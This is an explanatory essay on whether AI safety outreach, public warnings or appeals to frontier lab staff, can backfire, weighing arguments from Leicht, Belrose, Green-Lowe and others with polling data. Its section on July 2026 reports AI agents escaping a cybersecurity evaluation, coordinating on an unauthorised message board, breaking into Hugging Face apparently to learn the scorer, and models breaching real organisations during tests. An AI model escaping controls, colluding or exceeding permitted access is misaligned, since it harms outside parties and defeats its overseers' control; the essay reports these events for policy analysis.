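# Can AI safety outreach backfire? Public advocacy and appeals to frontier lab staff

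## What outreach means here and what would count as backfiring

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry is that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to align them, which means making them pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment will be once systems are smarter than their makers.

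Frontier labs are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Their researchers do capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and safety work, which aims to keep models under control or aligned. Some work does both. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it better behaved and easier to sell, so two people arguing over whether its trainer should quit may only disagree about which of these effects to count.

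Outreach is any attempt to change what people outside the AI safety field, who can include lab staff, believe or do about AI risk. People who worry about that risk disagree about two forms of outreach: warning voters and politicians that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and urging researchers at frontier labs to leave or move into safety work. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists both as ways to slow the technology, along with limiting the supply of computing power and changing how researchers publish. A worried voter can press a senator to act, while a worried researcher can stop building advanced AI immediately, though the employer can then hire someone who worries less.

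Campaigners also distinguish an inside game from an outside game. Inside players seek change through jobs, advice and private access. They work on lab safety teams, in government or at think tanks, as the news site Transformer explains in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Outside players rely on public pressure through protests, mass campaigns and, occasionally, hunger strikes. This distinction is separate from the choice of audience, because both approaches can target labs. The activist Michaël Trazzi put public pressure on a lab when he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. A safety researcher who takes a colleague to lunch and suggests changing teams is also trying to influence lab staff, but privately.

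### The test for backfire

Outreach backfires when it leaves advocates further from their own goal than they would have been without it. If the goal is to avoid a catastrophe, a campaign backfires when it lowers the chance of avoiding one. Nobody observes what that chance would have been without the campaign, so people can agree on every event of the past three years and still disagree about whether advocacy helped.

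The definition refers to the advocate's own goal because advocates want different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) worries that ordinary politics will turn most legislation "into ineffective compromises". A law that makes labs publish their safety tests would be a success for a group that campaigned for transparency, but MIRI might see little value in it. Poll numbers and signatures are even further from the goal, and matter only insofar as they lead to something that lowers the risk.

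Outreach can fail without backfiring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No lab did. But no lab would have paused without the letter either, so the lack of a pause doesn't show that the letter did harm. A critic would have to show, for instance, that the letter publicized the technology to people who then rushed to fund it.

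A setback also doesn't count as backfiring if the same outreach brings a larger benefit. People who know politics told MIRI to be more diplomatic. It declined, accepting that officials might discount it or stop inviting it for a while, because it judged that a reputation for plain speaking would matter more in the long run. That judgement may be wrong, but lost invitations alone would not show that it is.

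Opposition is the hardest form of backfiring to measure, because only the part that outreach provoked or brought forward should count. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with more than $100m to back candidates friendly to AI, and it is active in the 2026 midterm elections. The AI industry would probably have funded such candidates even without safety campaigns, because it has so much at stake. Four technology companies alone planned to spend $650bn on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026).

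Whether a campaign backfired depends on what would have happened without it. Imagine a group that began campaigning in January 2023 to make Americans warier of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question since 2021, and the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. In June 2026 it was again 52%. The group seems to have gained fourteen points if we start from 2022, but nothing if we start from 2023. Both comparisons ignore the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022 and which led millions of people to form their own view of AI. Suppose (these figures are invented) that ChatGPT alone would have taken concern to 45%. Then the campaign added seven points. If concern would instead have reached 58%, and the group's style made worry about AI look cranky, then the campaign lowered concern by six points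 and backfired, even though the published trend shows a large rise.

People who fear a backfire have these main routes in mind:

- Warnings persuade governments or investors that powerful AI is a prize, and the race to build it speeds up.
- Worry about AI becomes a badge of one party, and the other party turns against it.
- Companies and donors who feel threatened organise and outspend the campaign.
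- Forecasts that look wrong or extreme cost the field the trust of officials and experts.
- Pressure to act produces a law that misses the danger or burdens the wrong developers.
- The most cautious staff leave the labs, and the people who remain take the decisions.

Several of these fears are old. Grace recorded the writer Scott Alexander's argument that criticism of AI developers mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones build advanced AI first. She also listed the claim that safety-minded people inside capabilities teams push their employers towards safer choices. A campaign can do harm in one of these ways and good in others, so the test applies to its net effect.

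### From closed doors to open letters

For most of its history, the AI safety field avoided publicity. MIRI is a fair example of the change, partly because it has reversed itself before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It turned to the alignment problem around 2003, after one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that greater intelligence would not bring better morals. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) described its past outreach as aimed at technical people who might do relevant research. A few famous people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, did warn the public. But many people who understood the risk "largely kept silent about it over the years", according to MIRI's communications strategy, or talked only to other insiders.

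Part of the reason was strategic. Insiders feared that public or political attention could set off the race they wanted to prevent, as Transformer recounts in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Harm that comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even without giving new details, is called an attention hazard. The fear had some basis, since by Transformer's account Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought extinction risk to a wide readership, also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Other reasons were more social. In December 2022, Grace described a "quasi-taboo" on even discussing a deliberate slowdown. Her explanations include safety people's friendships with capabilities researchers, which they valued both for themselves and for the influence they brought, and the discomfort of obstructing other people's projects.

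So the field was badly prepared when ChatGPT got ordinary people talking about AI. A user of the forum LessWrong later asked, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, why nobody had built tools and plans for persuading the wider world years in advance. Two short public texts came out in the spring of 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and has 31,810 signatures. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Readers seem to have thought the letter asked for more than it did, because nine days later the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that it sought no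 ban on AI research in general or on products already in use. Yudkowsky went further in *TIME* that same month, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, as it does with nuclear war and pandemics. It did not ask anyone to stop anything, which helps explain why leaders of AI labs signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement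 was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks.

The reception surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week, and later that year Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI had also lost most of its hope that alignment research would succeed in time. It moved its effort towards policy and communications, and its 2024 plans included "a short, powerful book for general audiences".

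That book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and it calls for an international halt. It brought the bluntest version of the warning to general readers, and Soares toured to promote it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published the same autumn, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

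### The incidents of July 2026

The behaviour of AI systems then provided an argument. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.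 On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Campaigners caused none of these incidents, which alarmed people without their help. Anyone who credits advocates with the public mood of autumn 2026 therefore has to allow for the incidents and for the widespread concern that already existed. *Exclusive poll* (Axios, 2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three in four Democrats and Republicans alike thought AI could eventually threaten the human race. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that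 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival in September 2026, which looks less like a new alarm in light of the 2023 results. The two polls asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend in either direction. The same caution applies to the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, as reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

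Questions that pollsters repeated word for word are more useful, and the answers changed less than the headlines suggest. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By late September, after the break-ins, the figure was 53%. The big rise came earlier, when jobs and data centres were the prominent complaints. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) found that general views of AI had been flat since the spring, while opposition to a data centre nearby had risen 12 points. Its interviews ended the day before OpenAI identified its agents. Fear of extinction was also rising earlier, from March 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Reuters/Ipsos recorded a small increase afterwards in the share saying AI has a negative effect on society, from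 36% in August to 39% in September, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, but the margin of error was three points, so there may have been no real change.

Attention to AI changed more clearly. Before the incidents, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, while just 6% put AI among their top two issues. The second figure measures salience, the pollsters' term for how much an issue matters to people compared with others. AI's salience rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year, according to figures from the pollster David Shor that appear in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Even then, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues. That week followed the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and lab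 chiefs themselves called for a slower pace that month, so the incidents are not the only possible cause of the rise.

Lawmakers changed faster than voters. Soares used to struggle for their time, but about six turned up to a September meeting planned with a single representative, asking how long they had and what to do. It is very hard to separate the effect of the incidents on lawmakers from the effect of the advocacy. Representative Greg Casar had come to take extinction risk seriously because of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to its authors, thinks this prepared him and others to react when the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the book might have achieved little without the break-in, and some members who reacted might otherwise have treated the break-in as ordinary hacking. So the right baseline for anything that happened after July 2026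 is a world where the break-in still happened but nobody had spent the previous three years warning the public.

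## The case for restraint: quiet work with experts and officials

Quiet work on AI safety means persuading the few people who write policy or advise on it, and having something useful ready when they ask. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and also give governments something they already want. A ministry that cares about growth might support AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. A security agency might want a public body that can test models. Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also recommends drafting rules that no parliament would pass today, so that they are ready when an incident changes politicians' minds. The members of Congress who asked Soares in September 2026 what they should do needed drafts of this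 kind.

Whittlestone wants people to make the public case as well. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (3 September 2025) that one way of doing so would probably do more harm than good. He meant safety organisations deliberately building a movement by finding people with reservations about AI, teaching them the safety arguments, organising them into communities and mobilising them when a bill came up. He does not object to citizens who take up the issue by themselves, and he thinks their support already helps. The distinction is less clear when he tells policy organisations not to take advantage of the publicity around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then two weeks from publication, because that book was two people putting their argument to the public.

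### Demands that go out of date

Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, so useful requests have to keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand, because Chinese models have become more competitive and labs get more of their progress from computing power used after the main training run. A small group of experts can drop a request quickly, but people who joined a movement because of that request may feel betrayed. Leicht compares such a movement to the Brexit campaign, which united very different voters behind a single policy and, in his view, could not move them on to another.

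Brexit is an awkward example, because Nigel Farage has since gathered many of the same voters around migration and the complaint that elites thwarted them. So movements can change their demands, though the new demand may not be good policy. A better reply is that supporters don't have to follow the details. Joseph Miller, defending PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global halt, pointed out that most people don't understand the greenhouse effect in detail and don't need to understand alignment in detail either. Trade union members vote to strike and leave the pay formula to their negotiators. Leicht's premise holds if supporters insist on a particular technical rule after it has stopped being useful. It is a much weaker objection to a movement that asks for an international halt, where the question is whether a halt is the right demand.

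He adds that nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, which let them keep pursuing the same goal as they moved from seatbelts to car design to speed limits. Some apparent victories for AI campaigners may even be setbacks, for instance if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally. He thinks a movement that cannot measure its progress will settle for outdated requests and a general mood.

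But experts can't measure whether the risk is falling either, so a think tank that judges its progress by meetings with ministers can drift as far as a movement that judges its progress by turnout at marches. Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, recalls that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, directed $30m to OpenAI in 2017 and got a seat on its board in return. Critics of that grant would call it drift by a small, well-informed elite. The lack of a measure supports quiet work only if it misleads movements more than it misleads experts, and Leicht's only reason for thinking it does is that experts change course more easily.

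### Capture by stronger grievances

Leicht expects that arguments about loss of control will not draw large crowds, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general. These recruits will outnumber the people who joined because of AI safety, and politicians will find the recruits' demands easier to meet. A legislator can then satisfy a crowd that wants "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

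A March 2026 bill looks like a fair test of this prediction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, gave the purpose as ensuring "the safety of humanity". Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders's worry about AI is sincere, but finds the bill less focused than his speeches. It describes data centres as a target that combines concerns about rising electricity bills, the environment, AI and the companies behind it.

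In *Press Play To Continue*, written a week after the announcement, Leicht predicted that if such a coalition got near a majority, its sponsors would trade away the clauses that matter most for safety, such as export bans and limits on what companies do with unreleased models. They would do so because every other interest in the coalition has a bigger lobby than catastrophic risk does. They would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty takes far longer, so the United States would pause alone. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no say. He thinks this would be worse than no pause.

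*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) answers that an anti-AI movement is forming regardless of what Leicht wants, so people worried about extinction should join and steer it. The bill's text suggests they have had some success. It would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from existential risks and protect workers and the environment. Leicht had already dismissed this clause because supply chains can move and plenty of chips are abroad. Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of the campaign group Humans First, defends the broad coalition on other grounds. He told Transformer that people talk about the problems they feel now, and that this "doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

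In his rejoinder, Leicht agreed that the movement will come anyway. He wants to keep the extinction argument out of it, because advocates may be strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to make it international. According to the reply, it is hard to imagine advocates having exactly that much power. But that position doesn't seem so unusual, since they can endorse a bill with a press release but need a great many votes to get treaty terms into it. Leicht's argument also requires that the captured version of a pause raise the risk, and some people who fear extinction would happily take whatever delay a data-centre moratorium gave them.

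### The charge of manufactured support

Astroturfing is the practice of passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. Leicht believes that safety groups would discredit real public support if they tried to organise more of it. He argues that senators killed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because they thought the opposition was genuine. Calls from 5,000 worried people are useful to a senator as a sample of much wider public concern, but they stop being a sample once a foundation has paid to assemble the callers. Officials may then also ignore the people who would have called anyway.

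*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks drew on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says that a few donors have put more than $1bn into work on existential risk from AI. The donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. As evidence that the money had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. The polling does not show that the donors caused this gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had caused the distrust,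 one would expect the public to worry most about existential risk, which the donors were paying to publicise.

Sacks said this before Humans First existed. The Center for AI Safety then did roughly what Leicht had advised against. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported that two people from the centre incorporated Humans First in January 2026 and that the centre gave it a start-up loan. The group launched in March as a nonpartisan campaign and became a conservative one in April, with the Trump loyalist Amy Kremer as chair. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack, called it a fake grassroots movement. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that by May some of Trump's allies were asking whether it was astroturf. Kremer denied it, saying that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz,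 the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, and that it was already independent when she joined. She later told Transformer that the loan was still outstanding, but she would not give its size.

Transformer found that the charge was not widespread and came mostly from X and private conversations in Washington. But the president listens to some of the critics, and they seem to have helped push the group into its conservative rebrand. Moskovitz's foundation is Transformer's main funder, so a sceptic may want a second source. The most useful evidence comes from a protest in New Jersey that Humans First co-hosted. More than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and rain to oppose a local data centre, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Their anger was real, but anyone who traced the co-host's money would have had grounds to call the event manufactured,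 which is the combination Leicht feared.

The AI industry is open to the same charge. WIRED (2026) found that Build American AI, an industry-backed group, gave online creators lines about beating China, including one for parents worried about their children's data. On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 content projects through a media accelerator (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although some videos backed by safety groups never mention the direst forecasts. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted that Public First Action, which funds three pro-safety political committees, had publicly disclosed only one donor, Anthropic.

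Polls are the best reply to Leicht here. A senator who suspects that a foundation recruited the callers can look at polls of random samples, in which large majorities of both parties want AI to slow down. But polls have also found that few voters rank AI among their main concerns. Politicians learn from phone calls and crowded meetings that people care enough about an issue to vote on it, and a suspicion of astroturfing undermines that evidence. So the premise is weak if it means that officials will stop believing the public is worried, but stronger if it means that they will doubt the worry will affect how people vote.

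### Guilt by association

AI safety experts have credibility with officials, and Leicht thinks a movement would damage it. Most people don't know the field well, so they will judge it by whoever is most visible, and opponents will make sure the most visible people are those who behaved worst. The field's reputation already suffered when one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to be a fraudster.

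Two incidents show what he had in mind. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of the protest group Stop AI, and Transformer asked what this meant for the idea of an activist movement. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. In April 2026, a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail in an attack on Sam Altman. *AI populism's warning shots* reported that the attacker had joined a PauseAI chat server and written online about existential risk, but it did not claim to know his motive.

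Anyone can join an open chat server, and PauseAI's own conduct is mild. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, critics on one forum found little to object to beyond chants such as "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" A deeper problem for Leicht is that a frightened young man could learn that AI may kill everyone from a bestseller, or from a statement signed by the heads of three frontier labs. If the public concludes that this belief makes people dangerous, that will hurt even a professor who holds it and has never been near a protest. Restraint protects experts only if people would have blamed them less without the movement.

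Research on the radical flank effect, or how militant activists change support for moderates in the same cause, suggests that militants can also help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubted that anyone would separate a movement from policy groups that share its funders. In 2026 he added that there were no friendly moderates to benefit, because the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman repudiated the data-centre bill within hours. Their reaction shows what they think of a moratorium, but not whether the bill made audits or safety reports look more reasonable to them, as the theory predicts.

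### Narrow groups with their own members

Leicht would rather have various small organisations that can each honestly claim to represent a particular group of people. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group, which he credits with real progress on legislation about child sexual abuse material. Unions could speak about work, and artists about copyright. A group with one issue is harder to capture, and its mistakes won't embarrass safety researchers if outsiders don't think of it as a safety organisation. He expects such groups to provide political power and cover in one policy fight after another.

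The word "cover" is a problem. If safety donors support a youth group because nobody will connect it with AI safety, a hostile journalist who finds the connection will have a better story than Humans First provided. Whittlestone's rule would avoid this, since it requires that a proposal genuinely serve its other purpose and that advocates not use it to hide safety policy. The groups would then have to be worth supporting for what they do for young people or artists, even if extinction risk never came up.

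A constituency may not want what safety requires. Lawmakers can give parents a good law on abusive images without addressing the risk of losing control of AI. PauseAI argues that what is missing is a constituency that cares about existential risk itself. It reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its concerns but said she could not act without public support. Narrow groups are enough if modest laws are enough, and Leicht thinks modest laws are the right place to start. His plan begins with transparency and whistleblower protection, moves on to independent audits, and then adds targeted rules for whatever the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* raises the possibility that the auditors find that only a global halt would be enough, and without public support there would be no good way to respond to that finding.

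### Influence that looks like a grab for power

Richard Ngo's warning applies to quiet work too. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, gains influence in governments and companies, keeps research secret, and prefers to hire and fund people who share its fears. Outsiders can't check motives, so they look at who gains power and resist. Ngo's examples of resistance include press campaigns that treat the field as a conspiracy and the growth of a movement for faster, open-source AI. People who feel responsible for ensuring a good outcome may respond to each setback by trying to control more, which provokes more resistance.

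Much of this criticism is about insider influence, and little of it is about marches. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt complain about donors and the organisations they fund, and Landau-Taylor about members of the movement who hold key posts in the American and British governments. Ngo's remedies include informing the public, which he expects people to see as more legitimate, and caring more about whether officials are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. His argument therefore doesn't support keeping the subject among experts.

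A commenter on the essay suggested that the field could simply get better at winning power struggles. Ngo says that people tend to overestimate the harm of bad publicity and that avoiding it is often worse than enduring it. For his argument to justify restraint, the resistance would have to have done more harm than the influence did good, and he doesn't try to show that it has. His advice is easier to accept as a way of choosing between tactics such as publishing an argument, which people can judge for themselves, and placing an ally in a ministry, which they can't judge until they find out about it.

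### Persuading the government at all

Landau-Taylor's objection applies to private briefings as much as to public rallies. He argues that slowing AI to "buy time" fails even if its supporters are right about the technology, because they cannot say what will improve in the meantime. Government might become more competent, but he thinks American institutions are in decline, so a delay would leave the decision to worse people. Safety advocates might gain enough power to manage the transition themselves, but he says they disagree on policy and have a poor record, since their early warnings helped inspire the labs they now fear. Meanwhile, he expects that a government that came to believe in superintelligence would develop it for the military, as he says government has done with every powerful technology for a century. He wants people who are worried about AI to spend their careers making institutions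 work better in general.

Landau-Taylor doesn't mention that many supporters of a delay want it to give alignment research more time. Technical results can remain known even if institutions decay. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gave another reason for delay. Dangerous AI will probably cause smaller disasters before it causes a final one, and slower development leaves more time to learn from them. The break-in at Hugging Face may be one such warning. Landau-Taylor's case against delay therefore holds only if alignment research would make little progress in the extra years, or if institutional decline would outweigh whatever progress it made.

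His prediction about the military is harder to dismiss, because officials may hear that AI is powerful and miss the part about losing control. But it doesn't always hold. The United States did build biological weapons, but it renounced them in 1969. The prediction would hold for AI if officials thought they could control what they were building, but the most alarming public warnings are that they could not.

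### Winning a pause that does harm

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (16 September 2023), Nora Belrose describes how advocacy for a pause could succeed and still backfire. She compares the pause campaigners would design with the one real governments would pass. She expects the real one to leave out some countries and not restrict chip development, with three bad effects.

Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks they learn mainly by trying things on capable systems, and that the years of theory before GPT-3 achieved very little. Research would also move to illegal labs and to countries with weaker rules, and the least cautious researchers would be the most willing to go.

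The remaining effect is a hardware overhang, a stock of better chips that developers could suddenly use when the pause ended. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. AI could then improve in a sudden jump, and she thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment lies in such jumps, because people get no chance to correct mistakes between one system and the next. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for would have increased computing power per dollar by only about 15% at the same rate.

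Her point about research is also weaker than it was three years ago, because a pause today would leave researchers with models far beyond GPT-4 to study, including ones whose misbehaviour they badly need to understand. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* plays down the overhang for a different reason. It argues that AI systems taking over AI research would speed up progress far more than cheaper chips would.

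The remaining disagreement is about whether advocates would get a partial pause or a global one. Two days later, Rob Bensinger replied to the same debate in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), calling for an agreement among many countries. When critics described a national pause as a stopgap on the way to such a treaty, Belrose asked what happens if the treaty never comes. She also opposes a worldwide pause, because she fears that the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Her conclusion holds only if a partial pause is the likely outcome and worse than none, or if a global pause carries a danger as grave as the one it removes.

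None of this depends on who hears the message. A badly designed pause would do the same damage whether it came from private lobbying or a public campaign, and an advocate who agreed with all of Belrose's essay could still buy a newspaper advertisement calling for independent audits.

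## The case for telling the public and lawmakers plainly

If AI might kill everyone, everyone has a stake in whether companies build it, and people can't influence a decision they don't know about. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American branch, wrote in 2023 that it felt wrong to keep warnings from the public unless experts were on course to fix the problem in a way that required secrecy. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also objects that companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will affect all of humanity.

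Elmore makes an exception for quiet work that is succeeding. So most of the case for plain warnings is about whether quiet work does succeed, and what happens when advocates tell officials and voters what they really believe.

### What officials have heard

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress, and in 2025 he wrote a series of essays urging the AI safety field to move people from research into advocacy. His best evidence comes from his own meetings, where he found gaps in knowledge that could be filled without new research. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, didn't know that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of the House who didn't know that the inner workings of language models are hard for people to interpret. In April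 2025 the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

The head of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) gave a similar account of international bodies in an essay published shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that most of the people who organise AI summits or work at the UN, the OECD and the European Commission have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk, though a few have had one and dismissed the idea. He told readers to discount his view because his think tank does this kind of outreach, and at least one of his figures does need discounting. He counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and said the number doubled roughly every five and a half months. But going from five to 40 takes only three doublings, or about one every thirteen months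 over that period, so the faster rate could only describe a recent part of the rise.

Companies often talk to officials. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon, against fewer than 60 full-time advocates for AI governance nationwide. The head of CeSIA cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. Elmore argues that the public will get a message about AI whether or not safety advocates send one.

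Green-Lowe also answers Leicht's worry about provoking opponents by arguing that most of the lobbyists would have their jobs anyway, because the companies fight over copyright, electricity and privacy too. A bill takes months to get through Congress, and a public relations firm can start a campaign in a couple of weeks, so any serious bill will meet opposition whenever advocates introduce it. This argument seems right about a particular bill but is less convincing about election spending, since a company that fears a lasting movement may spend far more than it would to defeat one proposal.

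### Too many researchers

Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He worked from websites and LinkedIn pages and did not publish the list, so readers can't easily check how he classified people. Researchers also talk to officials, but when he counted some of their work as lobbying, the ratio was still almost three to one.

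He thinks this is backwards because research only helps by making advocates more effective. A building site with 1,000 carpenters can use a surveyor, but if there are only two people on the site, both should be putting up walls. Before a paper that catalogues the risks of open models can change what any company does, someone has to turn it into a proposal, someone else has to draft the law, and an advocate has to persuade legislators to pass it. There are so few advocates that most papers never get that far.

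The carpenters know what they are building, whereas Leicht doubts that anyone knows which AI policies would work. Green-Lowe replies with a deliberately modest policy that would require a company to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model, for instance from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a staff researcher with whistleblower protection. It is hard to see how this would make extinction more likely. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants might depend more on research into how governments would verify and enforce a treaty. Green-Lowe had a stake in the argument, because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group.

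### The limits of private access

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how gains from quiet advocacy can be lost. Advocates had taken technical proposals to his administration, which adopted some of them, but Trump later repealed the order. Green-Lowe thinks it would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly even if it had survived, because companies had to report the results of certain safety tests but could still release a model whose results were alarming. Someone who debated this with him valued the order more highly because it had drawn attention to safety testing and made it easier to talk about regulating how companies train models. The repeal didn't undo those effects. The next president could have repealed an order won by a public campaign just as easily, so the episode supports legislation more than publicity.

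Elmore predicted that safety people would keep helping AI companies and that much of the influence they hoped for in return would never come, because the companies don't need them. Outside pressure could give the companies a reason to need them. In 2023, independent testers depended on a lab's goodwill for access to its models, but a lab facing an angry public might beg them for an evaluation. Her example is animal welfare, where the Humane League attacked the meat producer Tyson on social media while the Good Food Institute welcomed Tyson's investment in a start-up that makes meat without slaughter. Leicht would answer that AI safety groups share too many funders to take separate roles like this.

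Quiet insiders may also reassure people without meaning to. Most of us wouldn't expect someone to help build a machine they think could kill us, so Elmore fears the public will decide that the danger is small or that the worry is insincere. The head of CeSIA often meets officials who assume that the people who build AI must know how to make it safe.

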